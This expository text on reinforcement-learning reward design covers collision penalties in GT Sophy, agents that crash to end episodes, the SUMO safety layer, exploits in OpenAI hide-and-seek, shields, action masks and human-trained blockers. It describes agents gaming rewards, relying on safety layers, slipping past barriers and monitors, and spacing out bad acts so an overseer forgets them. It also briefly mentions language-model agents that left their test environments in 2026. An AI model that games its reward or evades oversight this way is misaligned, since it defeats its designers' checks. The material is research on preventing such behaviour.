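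This is a subtler form of refusal than standing still. The agent still completed the course and collected its progress reward, but avoided only the part of the task that involved other cars. A designer who checked whether the car was moving, or even how fast it lapped an empty track, would have missed the problem.

The obvious remedy was to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. The team considered training a classifier, a program that would learn from labelled examples which driver was to blame, but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules by hand using their limited data and conversations with stewards. Sony AI reports that with every variation, the agent found ways to hit opponents without being penalised.

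In an internal test just over a week before a public race against top human players in July 2021, the agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked them aggressively when they tried to pass. The test drivers concluded that the stewards would disqualify such agents. Wurman and colleagues report that the more accurately they tried to model blame, the more aggressive the stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies to be.

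More accurate rules can produce worse driving because the agent can learn to exploit the exact boundary of a rule. Suppose a rule always penalises the car behind. An agent can then swerve in front of an opponent and get hit without a penalty. If the designer adds an exception for swerving, the agent may find that moving across slowly has the same effect. This example is hypothetical, because neither account of GT Sophy matches loopholes to rules. But each condition that excuses a collision leaves some contact unpenalised, and training will favour that contact if it helps the agent win.

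Contact could help GT Sophy earn reward. The agent earned a bonus for gaining ground on nearby opponents and lost points when they gained ground on it. Wurman and colleagues added this bonus because, with the progress reward alone, an agent could learn to follow a fast opponent without trying to overtake. The bonus doesn't depend on how the agent gains ground, so it rewards pushing a rival off the road as well as passing cleanly.

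### A small general penalty with larger ones on top

For the races themselves, the team returned to penalising every collision, but kept that penalty small and added others for the worst cases. The total was a sum of up to three terms:

- **Any collision:** a fixed charge whenever the agent touched another car, whoever was to blame.
- **Rear-end collision:** a charge proportional to the squared difference in velocity when the agent hit a car in front of it.
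- **Unsporting collision:** a further fixed charge, on the Circuit de la Sarthe only, when the agent ran into the back or side of an opponent on a straight, or was in a collision in a curve that didn't come from an opponent hitting it from behind.

The general penalty closes the loopholes because the game detects every contact and the penalty applies regardless of fault. As long as it is small, it doesn't make the agent avoid other cars. The selective penalties can be larger, since an agent that races fairly seldom incurs them. They don't have to identify blame perfectly either, because a collision they miss still incurs the general penalty. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, Wurman and colleagues also tried raising the general penalty, which made the agent very timid.

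The change came in the last week before the July race, and the new agents weren't disqualified. According to Sony AI, they received two collision infractions and one warning, while the human team received one infraction. The humans won by 86 points to 70. GT Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52, but in that day's race on the Circuit de la Sarthe it still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The agents had become acceptable opponents, but these few incidents don't show that they raced as cleanly as the humans.

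The July results also can't be attributed to the new penalties alone. In the same week, the researchers changed other training settings, trained a new batch of agents and selected the best ones after extensive tests. For October, a committee narrowed down thousands of saved policies using race results, collision measures and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists. This selection could remove faults that no term in the reward described, such as blocking an opponent without touching it.

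A later experiment better isolates the effect of the penalties. Wurman and colleagues removed either the general collision penalty or all the collision penalties from the October agent's reward, retrained the agent, and raced it against copies of the October agent. Both changes made the agent notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged the resulting policies much too unsporting. The small general penalty therefore helped restrain the agent even when the selective penalties were also in place.

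A single setting didn't suit the whole race, however. For the crowded start on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the team tried many reward functions before finding a policy that the test drivers accepted and that didn't lose too many places. In October, they used that policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the car in first place collided with a human driver in the first chicane and slid off the course. It fell to last place but recovered to win.

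### Why the general penalty became tolerable

The final reward included the same kind of general collision penalty that had made the earliest agents too cautious. Sony AI says the penalty no longer had this effect because GT Sophy had become much better at driving near other cars and was training against better opponents.

The gain in skill came from larger networks, better learning algorithms, practice in a wider range of racing situations and better information about nearby cars. An early version detected opponents with a fan of virtual rays that measured distance. Cars could disappear between rays, and the rays didn't directly show whether an opponent was speeding up or slowing down. The final version received a list of nearby cars with their positions, velocities and accelerations. An agent that can predict a rival's movement has fewer accidents at the same distance from other cars, so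 the penalty can be larger before avoiding traffic becomes the better policy.

The choice of training opponents affects accidents that the agent can't prevent by itself. To measure this, the researchers trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them against the October version of GT Sophy. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers achieved middling scores and caused many collisions, because those drivers behaved too uniformly to prepare them for anyone else. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned that a collision was likely whenever another car was near, so they kept away from other cars and weren't very competitive. Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents produced the best results for both scores and collisions.

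A collision penalty can be too large with one set of training opponents and acceptable with another, even if the reward function and learning algorithm stay the same. If an agent avoids traffic, its designer may need to change the training opponents before lowering the penalty.

Lee and colleagues later used a similar combination for their camera-based agent and published the weights. The agent loses 6 points for contact with another car, plus 0.5 times the squared difference in speed, and it earns 3 points for each metre gained on a nearby opponent. Suppose the penalty applies at every step of contact and speeds are in metres per second. A one-step bump at a speed difference of 5 m/s then loses the agent 18.5 points. If the bump lets the agent move from level with a rival to 20 metres ahead, it earns 60 points. A clean pass would earn the same 60 points without the penalty, so the agent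 gets more reward by passing cleanly when it can. When it can't, a short bump can still increase its total reward, unless the speed difference is more than about 10 m/s or the contact lasts for several steps.

Lee and colleagues tested this agent from last place behind 19 built-in drivers and compared it with a human world champion who started in the same position. They chose versions of the agent that had spent less time in contact with other cars than the champion had in his worst run. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the agent still spent more time in contact overall than the champion did. Lee and colleagues attributed this to randomness in the game, which can leave the cars in very different positions after the first corner, where most of the collisions happen. A version of GT Sophy with exact information about its opponents' positions had fewer collisions there, which suggests that better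 perception, rather than a larger penalty, was part of the remedy.

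## When the agent can escape by ending the episode

When the toy car lost 1 point per step, driving into the nearest wall scored better than a clean lap, because the crash ended the episode and the car stopped losing points. A designer who sees this will probably add a penalty for crashing, and can calculate in advance how large it has to be.

### The cost of the steps that remain

Suppose each step costs c points, T steps remain, and a crash ends the episode for a single penalty P. An agent that carries on pays c now, $\gamma c$ at the next step, $\gamma^2 c$ at the one after that, and so on. Crashing therefore pays whenever:

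$$P < \frac{c\,(1 - \gamma^T)}{1 - \gamma}$$

Without discounting, the right-hand side is c times T. If c is 0.5 and 4,900 steps remain, the penalty has to exceed 2,450 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, it has to exceed only about 50.

| Discount factor | 100 steps left | 500 steps left | 4,900 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 31.7 | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| 0.999 | 47.6 | 196.8 | 496.3 |
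| 1 | 50 | 250 | 2,450 |

The difference is so large because a discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on the average return as a 1 percent chance of the episode ending at each step. Rewards more than a few hundred steps away hardly affect the return. Raising the discount factor helps when a penalty arrives late, but here, raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the necessary penalty about ten times as large.

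### A safety layer that did the driving

The values 0.5 and 4,900 come from a traffic project described in *Reward Redesign*, a page of project documentation rather than a reviewed study. One automated car shares a ring road with simulated human drivers in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Its task is to help keep traffic moving steadily at 15 metres per second. The reward subtracts the squared errors in the cars' speeds, the squared error in the automated car's distance from the car ahead, and a small amount for accelerating or braking hard, so it is 0 for perfect driving and negative otherwise.

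At first, the project left on SUMO's safety layer, which silently replaces any speed command that would make the car hit the one in front. The trained agent commanded an acceleration of about 1.5 m/s² nearly all the time, and SUMO changed the resulting speed on 99.1 percent of steps (4,829 of 4,872). The average change was only 0.17 m/s, roughly what that acceleration adds in a tenth of a second, but SUMO did all the braking. Agents trained with three different learning algorithms learned some version of this policy.

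The layer corrected unsafe acceleration but carried out unnecessary braking as commanded, which widened the gap and lowered the reward. An agent that always accelerated therefore avoided unnecessary braking and faced no consequences for accelerating unsafely.

The project then switched the layer off and added three safeguards of its own: a penalty that grew as the gap shrank below 5 metres, an automatic emergency brake below 2.5 metres, and a 1-point penalty for a collision, which also ended the episode. The agent began to crash. The emergency brake was too weak, because braking at its limit of 3 m/s² over 2.5 metres removes only about 3.9 m/s of closing speed. A second attempt limited unsafe accelerations before they reached SUMO and added an adjustable penalty for following too closely, but the agent still crashed.

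*Reward Redesign* attributes both failures to the reward. The agent lost about 0.5 points per step while driving, or 2,500 over a full episode of 5,000 steps, but only 1 point for a collision. By crashing at step 100, it avoided losing about 2,450 points. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the collision penalty was about 50 times too small. The penalty for a small gap may have made matters worse because it applied at every step, so the agent lost fewer points if it closed the last 5 metres faster.

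The project also tried changing how the learning algorithm recorded a crash. The algorithm trains a network to predict the future return from each situation. When an episode terminates, the algorithm counts the future return as 0. When an episode is truncated, meaning cut short, the algorithm adds the network's prediction instead. The project labelled crashes as truncations, so a crash also counted the predicted return from the driving the agent had skipped. If the prediction was −50, a crash now counted as −51 instead of −1.

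In principle, an accurate prediction would cancel exactly what the agent saves by crashing, so *Reward Redesign* is too harsh when it dismisses this fix as an added complication that leaves the incentive problem in place. But the prediction for a crashed car is unlikely to be accurate, because nothing follows a crash in training to correct it. The fix also makes crashing only 1 point worse than driving on.

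### Is a fixed penalty really hopeless?

The project's final design turns the cost into a reward that is never negative. Let J be the total cost of a step and $J_{\max}$ the highest cost possible. The new reward is:

$$r = \frac{\max(J_{\max} - J,\ 0)}{J_{\max}}$$

In the documentation's example with four cars, $J_{\max}$ is 875.9. Perfect driving earns 1 point per step, and typical driving, which used to lose 0.5 points, now earns about 0.94. A crash earns 0 and forfeits all later reward. The idea comes from EnduRL, another project on the same ring-road problem. *Reward Redesign* reports that the approach now works, even with the earlier method of limiting accelerations, but gives no supporting results.

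It also claims that no fixed collision penalty can robustly solve the problem, because the size needed depends on the length of the episode and the scale of the reward. The formula supports only part of this. With a discount factor of 0.99, steps beyond the next few hundred make little difference, and any penalty well above 50 would have made typical driving better than crashing. The documentation doesn't state which discount factor the project used, but even without discounting, a penalty above 2,500 would have been enough for episodes of 5,000 steps. Penalties of this size probably wouldn't have made the agent refuse to drive either. With four cars, a parked car that brings the whole ring to a halt loses at least 6.75 points per step, far more than it loses by driving.

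The redesign is equivalent to a fixed penalty. Multiplying the new reward by 8.759 gives the old reward plus 8.759 points per step. An agent that crashes loses these extra points on every later step, a discounted total of about 876 points at a discount factor of 0.99. As long as the time limit is far away, the new reward therefore ranks policies exactly as the old one would with a crash penalty of 876. Its main advantage is that the loss adjusts automatically when the designer changes the discount factor, the episode length or the reward weights. With a fixed penalty, the designer has to recalculate it each time, and the project's concern about fragile tuning is justified to that extent.

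The redesign does less to solve the original problem. The project proposes using it with SUMO's safety layer back on, arguing that positive rewards give the agent a reason to drive well instead of always accelerating. But when the layer prevents crashes, every episode lasts equally long, so adding the same amount to each step's reward raises every policy's return equally. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change how the policies rank either. If constant acceleration was the best policy before, it still is. Penalizing the agent whenever SUMO overrides a command would address that shortcut more directly.

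### When only a beginner should crash

On the ring road, crashing scored better than even competent driving. In other cases, ending the episode scores better only than what an agent can do early in training. The best-known example is a simulated wolf that ran into a boulder instead of chasing sheep. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 point for hitting a boulder and lost 0.1 points for every second. After 20,000 training iterations, it had learned that it lost fewer points by hitting a boulder than by chasing sheep and failing to catch one.

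With these values, ten seconds of fruitless chasing lost the wolf as many points as crashing into a boulder. But a chase could be worthwhile even if the wolf hunted poorly. A 20-second chase that succeeds with probability q earns 10q − 2 on average, which beats the −1 from an immediate crash once q is above 10 percent. The designer, who went by Sdust, likewise blamed too little training, and the wolf learned to catch sheep after the team trained it for longer.

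The story is an anecdote, since ChinAI summarises a Chinese news article that reports Sdust's comments in a video. It was widely shared as a joke about overwork, with the wolf as a burnt-out employee. The reported values suggest that the designer has to compare the crash penalty with what the current agent would lose by carrying on, which is usually more for a beginner than for an expert. On the toy circuit, a crash penalty of 30 would keep a capable driver off the wall, because it would lose only 30 points in all on a clean lap. A car that can't yet finish a lap, and wanders until the 200-step limit, loses nearly 200 points and would still do better by crashing.

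*TORCS Corkscrew Challenge*, a write-up of a project in the racing simulator TORCS, offers a similar explanation but doesn't test it. The agent kept crashing at an S-shaped bend 2,400 metres into a 3,600-metre track. The author suspected that crashing fast earned more points than driving slowly, because the agent had collected about 2,000 points by then and lost only 500 in the crash. The author replaced the flat penalty with 200 points plus a tenth of the distance covered in metres, and the agent began to get past the bend. A harsher penalty can't explain the improvement, because the penalty for a crash there fell to 440 points. The author also increased the bonuses for distance at the same time.

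The agent then began slowing almost to a halt before difficult sections. After three seconds, a detector for stuck cars ended the episode and deducted 10 points, much less than the penalty for a crash. The author interpreted this as a deliberate escape and made the detector act at once whenever speed fell below 20 km/h. The share of episodes that ended this way dropped from 62 to 18 percent. Yet the penalty was still 10 points and the agent could now escape sooner, so the change gave an agent that was escaping deliberately no clear reason to stop. Other changes to the reward, including a bonus for speed, may have contributed more to the drop.

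### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to keep an agent from ending its episode early is a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step it lasts. If the bonus is at least as large as the penalty for a step, the agent no longer loses points by staying in the episode. For the same reason, ending the episode when a simulated robot drops below a set height can teach it to stay upright, provided that its steps earn positive reward.

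A survival bonus can also reward an agent for delaying. Suppose the toy circuit's checkpoints each give points only once, so that shuttling earns nothing, and the designer replaces the time penalty with a bonus of 0.2 points per step. A quick lap then earns 30 points, while a car that waits just before the finish line and crosses on step 200 earns 60. Discounting doesn't necessarily prevent this. At a discount factor of 0.99, delaying the 11 points at the finish line by one step reduces their value by about 0.11 points, so waiting is worthwhile if the bonus per step is larger than that.

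Non-negative rewards have the same weakness, because they contain a survival bonus even if the designer doesn't call it one. This does no harm on the ring road, where the car has no destination. In a task with a finish, the designer can give the agent the bonus for all unused steps when it succeeds, and nothing when it crashes, so that it loses no reward by finishing early.

Another option is to put a crashed car back on the track and let the episode continue, so that the agent can't escape the remaining penalties by crashing. The Gran Turismo agents' episodes also continued after they scraped a wall, and the agents with a large fixed penalty stood still. However, the reset may become a shortcut. If a hairpin takes ten steps to drive and a crashed car reappears beyond it after six, crashing is faster unless the crash penalty outweighs the four steps saved. Putting the car back where it was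 before the mistake avoids this. The method is also much easier to use in a simulator than with a real robot, which a crash may destroy.

Designers often impose time limits only to divide training into manageable pieces. If the task would continue past the limit, the learning algorithm should record the cut-off as a truncation and add the predicted future return. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step under a discount factor of 0.99, so that driving indefinitely is worth 100 points. If training stops the car every 100 steps and the algorithm counts each stop as a true ending, the average value it learns from is only about 37, and the car appears to have much less to lose by crashing. With episodes of 5,000 steps, the average is 98, so the error hardly matters.

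Truncation is appropriate only for endings that the agent can't bring about. In TORCS, the agent can trigger the detector for stuck cars by slowing down, even though the detector may look like a time limit. The designer should therefore treat that ending as a real termination and make sure that it gives the agent a lower return than carrying on.

### Learning from whoever ends the episode

Sometimes the designer doesn't know what will end the episode. A passenger may stop a self-driving car because the ride has become uncomfortable, without explaining what was wrong. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study this situation in a model they call the TerMDP. Each action adds a hidden cost to the passenger's running total, and the probability of ending the ride at step h is:

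$$\rho\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t - b\right), \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here b sets how patient the passenger is. If b is 5, a passenger with no complaints has about a 0.7 percent chance of ending the ride at each step. Once the costs add up to 3, the chance is about 12 percent. Because rewards are never negative and the agent earns nothing after the ride ends, it has no reason to seek termination, but it has to learn which behaviour makes the passenger end the ride.

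The method, called TermPG, trains three neural networks to estimate the hidden costs and uses the lowest of the three estimates, so that the agent doesn't avoid unfamiliar behaviour too soon. The networks also learn from steps at which the ride continued, because these suggest that the recent behaviour was tolerable. TermPG adds the running total of estimated costs to what the agent observes, and discounts future rewards by the estimated chance that the ride will last long enough for the agent to collect them.

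Tennenholtz and colleagues compared this with deducting a fixed penalty whenever the episode ended. In a driving game, the hidden cost came either from collecting coins or from a model of human passengers, built from 512 occasions on which five people had stopped a recorded drive. The researchers also used simplified Atari games with hidden costs of their own. The table gives the average reward over five training runs, before any penalties:

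| Method | Coins | Human passengers | Space Invaders | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Standard training with a fixed penalty | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| TermPG with a fixed penalty | 8.4 | 7.7 | 11.8 | 5.1 |

The fixed penalty helped standard training in three of these four tasks and hurt it in Breakout. TermPG did better in all four, although with human passengers its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. A single penalty at the end doesn't identify which action caused the problem, and the estimated costs supply some of that information. Using them slowed training by 67 percent on average.

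An agent trained this way learns what a passenger will tolerate, which may differ from what the passenger wants. In the driving game, the simulated passenger forgot anything more than 30 decisions earlier. An agent could exploit this by spacing out its bad manoeuvres so that the passenger never remembered enough of them to be likely to stop the car.

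## Walls, bridges and blocked actions

If a barrier makes the shortcut impossible, the agent learns the best of the remaining behaviours, and the designer doesn't have to work out how large a penalty would need to be. That calculation would depend on how much reward the shortcut gives, how often a sensor would catch it and how heavily the agent discounts future reward.

A barrier only works if it blocks every route to the shortcut, because the agent tends to find any open route that earns reward during training. The simulator also has to enforce the barrier in every situation the agent can reach. The barrier itself must not help the agent earn reward, as racetrack walls did when cars ground along them instead of braking. All three weaknesses appeared in a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI.

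### Hide-and-seek without an edge

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and fixed walls. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 40 percent of the episode, the seekers couldn't move and neither team gained or lost points. At each step after that, the hiders earned 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers' reward was the opposite.

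Before the play area had a boundary, the hiders could run away indefinitely. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders carried a wall with them to block the seekers' view and always won. But according to a summary on the technology site Packt Hub, the hiders carried a box and ran away only in rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving.

Baker and colleagues ended this with walls and a penalty, but it is hard to tell which did more. They deducted 10 points from agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square. They also randomly varied whether there were exterior walls, so in some episodes the penalty was probably the only restraint. They don't specify how often the penalty applied, and its strength depends on that. A hider that stays out of sight for all 144 scoring steps earns 144 points, and one that is always in view loses 144. A single deduction of 10 would hardly deter a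 hider with no other way to escape. If the deduction applied at every step outside, a hider would lose 9 points for each hidden step there, compared with 1 point for each step in view inside the square.

A milder form of running away also persisted when Baker and colleagues trained one hider against one seeker, without walls and with boxes placed at random. The hider still ran off with boxes as shields, but the more elaborate strategies never appeared.

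In the full game, the agents built their own barriers. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders locked boxes together into shelters. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to push ramps against the shelters and jump in. After another 10 million, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the playground and locking them there. The researchers expected the contest to end there.

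After 380 million episodes in total, however, the seekers began moving a box next to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and "surfing" it to the shelter. They could do this because agents could move themselves without touching the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. Locking the ramps had kept the seekers out for roughly 270 million episodes, but this route had been open the whole time. A designer who tested a barrier like this for a few million episodes would have concluded that it worked.

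The hiders also learned to get ramps out of the playground. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, the physics engine let it pass through the wall, and the seekers could no longer reach it. The penalty for leaving didn't cover this because it applied to agents, not objects. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking an object outside, a rule that would have covered the ramp.

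In another variant, the hiders exploited a restriction on the seekers. The seekers earned 3 points for each piece of food they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues immobilised the seekers for the first half of each episode, expecting the hiders to use this time to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and boxed them in. The researchers had added a 1-point penalty for going too near the wall, to keep the hiders close to the food, but it took effect only after the seekers could move.

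### Removing the reason to leave

The StarCraft agents ran out of their zone so that the game's built-in player would fight for them. This was far simpler than winning by themselves, which would have required learning precise control of each unit as well as teamwork. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that the reward was rising and that the team thought training was going to plan until they looked at what the agents were doing.

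The researchers kept the built-in player from taking over, so leaving no longer brought an agent any help, however it got out. A fence would have failed if it had a single gap. Where a designer can find the source of a shortcut's reward, removing that source is often safer than guarding every path to it. The anecdote includes no measurements from after the change, so it is only an example of this. Boundaries also fail outside games. In 2026, agents built on language models left the environments in which their developers were testing them.

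### What a cut-off can hide

Simulated robots that learn to walk usually train with a height cut-off, which ends the episode when the torso drops below a set level. This saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without the cut-off, a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the ground would collect penalties that make its good steps look bad. But the cut-off also rules out every way of moving with a low torso, including any that would work.

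Dharna and colleagues describe a research team that removed the cut-off. The team used an algorithm that rewards a robot for moving in new ways, and sorted the results by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that a walking robot couldn't have a value near zero. Without the cut-off, the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

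The cut-off had therefore been suppressing a gait that worked. This makes a robot's upright posture in the standard task weak evidence that the reward is well designed, since the cut-off would keep the robot upright even if the reward didn't depend on posture. The algorithm was searching for unusual gaits, however, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary agent rewarded for speed would slide on its hips.

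A barrier can also easily get credit for something a penalty achieved. A hobbyist trained a small wheeled robot to drive around an apartment at about 40 centimetres per second, with the agent choosing the steering angle ten times a second. The robot lost reward when it hit an obstacle and earned nothing for driving. It first learned to drive in tight circles, which kept it from hitting anything. To fix this, the hobbyist added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight, and a limit on how far the steering angle could change between decisions.

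Afterwards, the robot steered smoothly and tended to drive straight for longer. The penalty probably stopped the circling, while the steering limit helped with the smoothness. The limit can't have stopped the circling, because a circling robot keeps its steering angle constant. Even with both fixes, the robot was unreliable at its task. It learned to avoid some obstacles in the apartment but not new ones, changes in the light affected it, and the hobbyist couldn't consistently measure any increase in how long it drove without a collision.

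### A bridge with rails

Barriers and penalties can also help each other. On the invented bridge, no penalty could make an agent cross if it slipped on a fifth of its steps, but with rails, a penalty could. The result below comes from a calculation rather than an experiment.

If the rails are too high to climb, the agent can't leap, so no penalty is needed to make it cross. If the agent can climb over the rails but can't slip through them, leaping still earns 14 points, but every attempt to cross succeeds and earns 10. Any penalty above 4 points for going over the side makes crossing the better choice. The penalty has no upper limit, because an attempt to cross never incurs it.

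But the agent can also learn to rely on the rails. Suppose it loses 0.1 points per step and can cross either in ten careful steps down the middle or in five quick ones pressed against a rail. The careful crossing earns 9 points and the quick one earns 9.5, so the agent learns to press against the rail. While the rails are up, the designer sees an agent that always gets across, but it will fall at once if the designer removes them.

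A small penalty for touching the rail corrects this. The leaning agent touches it five times, while the careful one touches it about twice, when it slips. A penalty between about 0.17 and 4 points per touch makes the careful crossing better than both leaning on the rail and leaving the bridge for 1 point. Rails therefore let the designer replace a rare, disastrous penalty with a frequent, mild one, which is much easier to learn from.

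The number of touches also indicates when the rails can be removed. An agent that still slips on a fifth of its steps would complete ten careful steps without rails only about 11 percent of the time, so it needs them until practice makes it slip less often.

### Masks and shields

A designer can also leave the environment unchanged and restrict the agent's choice of actions. The simplest method is action masking. A policy network typically gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A mask removes the forbidden actions before this step, so the agent can't pick them. If a policy would choose among three actions with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, masking the first raises the other two to 60 and 40 percent.

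In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) studied masks for strategy games, whose rules make many actions invalid at any moment. They gave a theoretical justification for masking and found that it became more important as the number of invalid actions grew.

Without a mask, the agent has to learn from bad results which actions to avoid, and it can start avoiding them even where they are valid. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) traces the problem to features that the network shares between situations. For example, an agent that can open doors might spend its early training in rooms without any. Each failed attempt makes the agent less likely to try again, and the shared features spread this effect to rooms it hasn't visited yet. When the agent reaches a room with a door, it may rarely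 try to open it. A penalty for invalid actions could have the same side effect, which a mask avoids.

Masking requires knowing which actions to forbid, and dangerous actions are often harder to recognize than moves that break a game's rules. A shield is a program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they reach the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model permits. It finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to another such state.

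One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Opening the valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore refuses to open it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres with no outflow. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because closing it could drain 3 litres. The shield blocks a decision that could cause an overflow, whereas a penalty would come only after that decision.

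A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions as a mask does, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice. If it replaces the choice, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues describe either punishing the action that the agent proposed or crediting that action with the reward that the replacement earned. Crediting it gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. The ring-road car had learned to rely on its shield in this way, accelerating constantly while SUMO's safety layer did the braking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the network that predicts future reward on the action that was actually carried out.

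Alshiekh and colleagues also compared shields with penalties. In a small grid world with walls and bombs, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. With large penalties for unsafe actions and no shield, it failed to reach the maximum reward. With a shield, it reached the maximum. It also did so with neither a shield nor large penalties, but broke safety rules along the way. In a second grid, which had a moving opponent, only one agent found the best path. Its shield checked its three preferred actions in order, and it was not punished for the rejected ones. An agent with the same shield that was punished for rejected actions found a worse path.

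In a simple driving task, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing its score. But the tasks were small, and in the grid worlds the shield had an exact model of the environment, which a designer can rarely provide for a real robot.

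### Where newer shields succeed and fail

Later work confirms that a shield can protect even a bad policy. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a shield reduced a navigating robot's collisions to zero at every skill level tested, including for an agent that the researchers had deprived of its distance sensor. However, the robot could end up moving back and forth without making progress until the researchers added rules that took its recent movements into account.

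Designers often want a shield to interfere as little as possible, so it intervenes only when the agent is about to do something unsafe. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this can force the agent into safe but poor behaviour. A car that approaches an obstacle at full speed may have no safe option except an emergency stop, although a slight turn a few seconds earlier would have let it drive on.

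*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents with and without shields in grid worlds, averaged over five training runs. On a slippery map with lava, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and broke the safety rule only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but broke the rule throughout training. A designer who looked only at its reward would have thought it had learned to be safe. On another map, an opponent chased the agent. The unshielded agent never learned to get away, and its reward stayed low. The shielded agent avoided the opponent from the start, so its training could focus on reaching the goal.

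These results depend on the model behind the shield. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may still break the rule if the model's structure doesn't match the real environment. One remedy is to learn the model from data and keep updating the shield during training, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This creates a trade-off between safety and exploration. If the shield wrongly forbids a safe action, the agent never tries it and so never collects the data that would correct the mistake. But letting the agent try forbidden actions exposes it to the ones that really are dangerous.

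### A human who blocks mistakes

When nobody can write down the safety rule, a person can watch the agent and block its mistakes. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. They defined one catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner.

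For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched the agent play a slowed-down game and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for each attempt. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers set its threshold to avoid missing catastrophes, even if that meant blocking some harmless actions.

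In Pong and Space Invaders, the supervised agents played well without causing any catastrophes, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but some deaths still occurred.

Road Runner was harder partly because an agent could score more by dying. Dying at the right moment lets it repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the difficult second one. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer, the Coyote. The Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger in such an unusual position, and the death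 rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

Such a barrier is expensive to build. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time it takes as:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one situation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of situations the person has to watch for each example. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, so collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. Training a Blocker therefore takes much less human time while the agent is still making plenty of mistakes.

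Robotics researchers are trying to reduce this work. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), existing methods learn from a person's interventions but generally still need that person to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* assigns these tasks to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot's policy, and involves the person only as a last resort. The Road Runner agent's discovery in the corner is a good reason to keep a person available.

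### Taking the barrier away

Some barriers disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. For example, a height cut-off in a simulator no longer limits the robot once it moves to the real world. Whether this matters depends on what the agent learned while the barrier was in place.

Researchers disagree about whether a shield can be removed after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that a designer may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, or keep it as a monitor if the policy has no safety guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield that corrects the agent's choices must stay on. An agent punished for unsafe proposals may still make some, and an agent given credit for the shield's replacement actions never had to learn which of its own proposals were unsafe. Removing a mask poses a similar risk because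 the agent has never tried the forbidden actions. Their scores reflect only their starting values and any changes caused by training on other actions.

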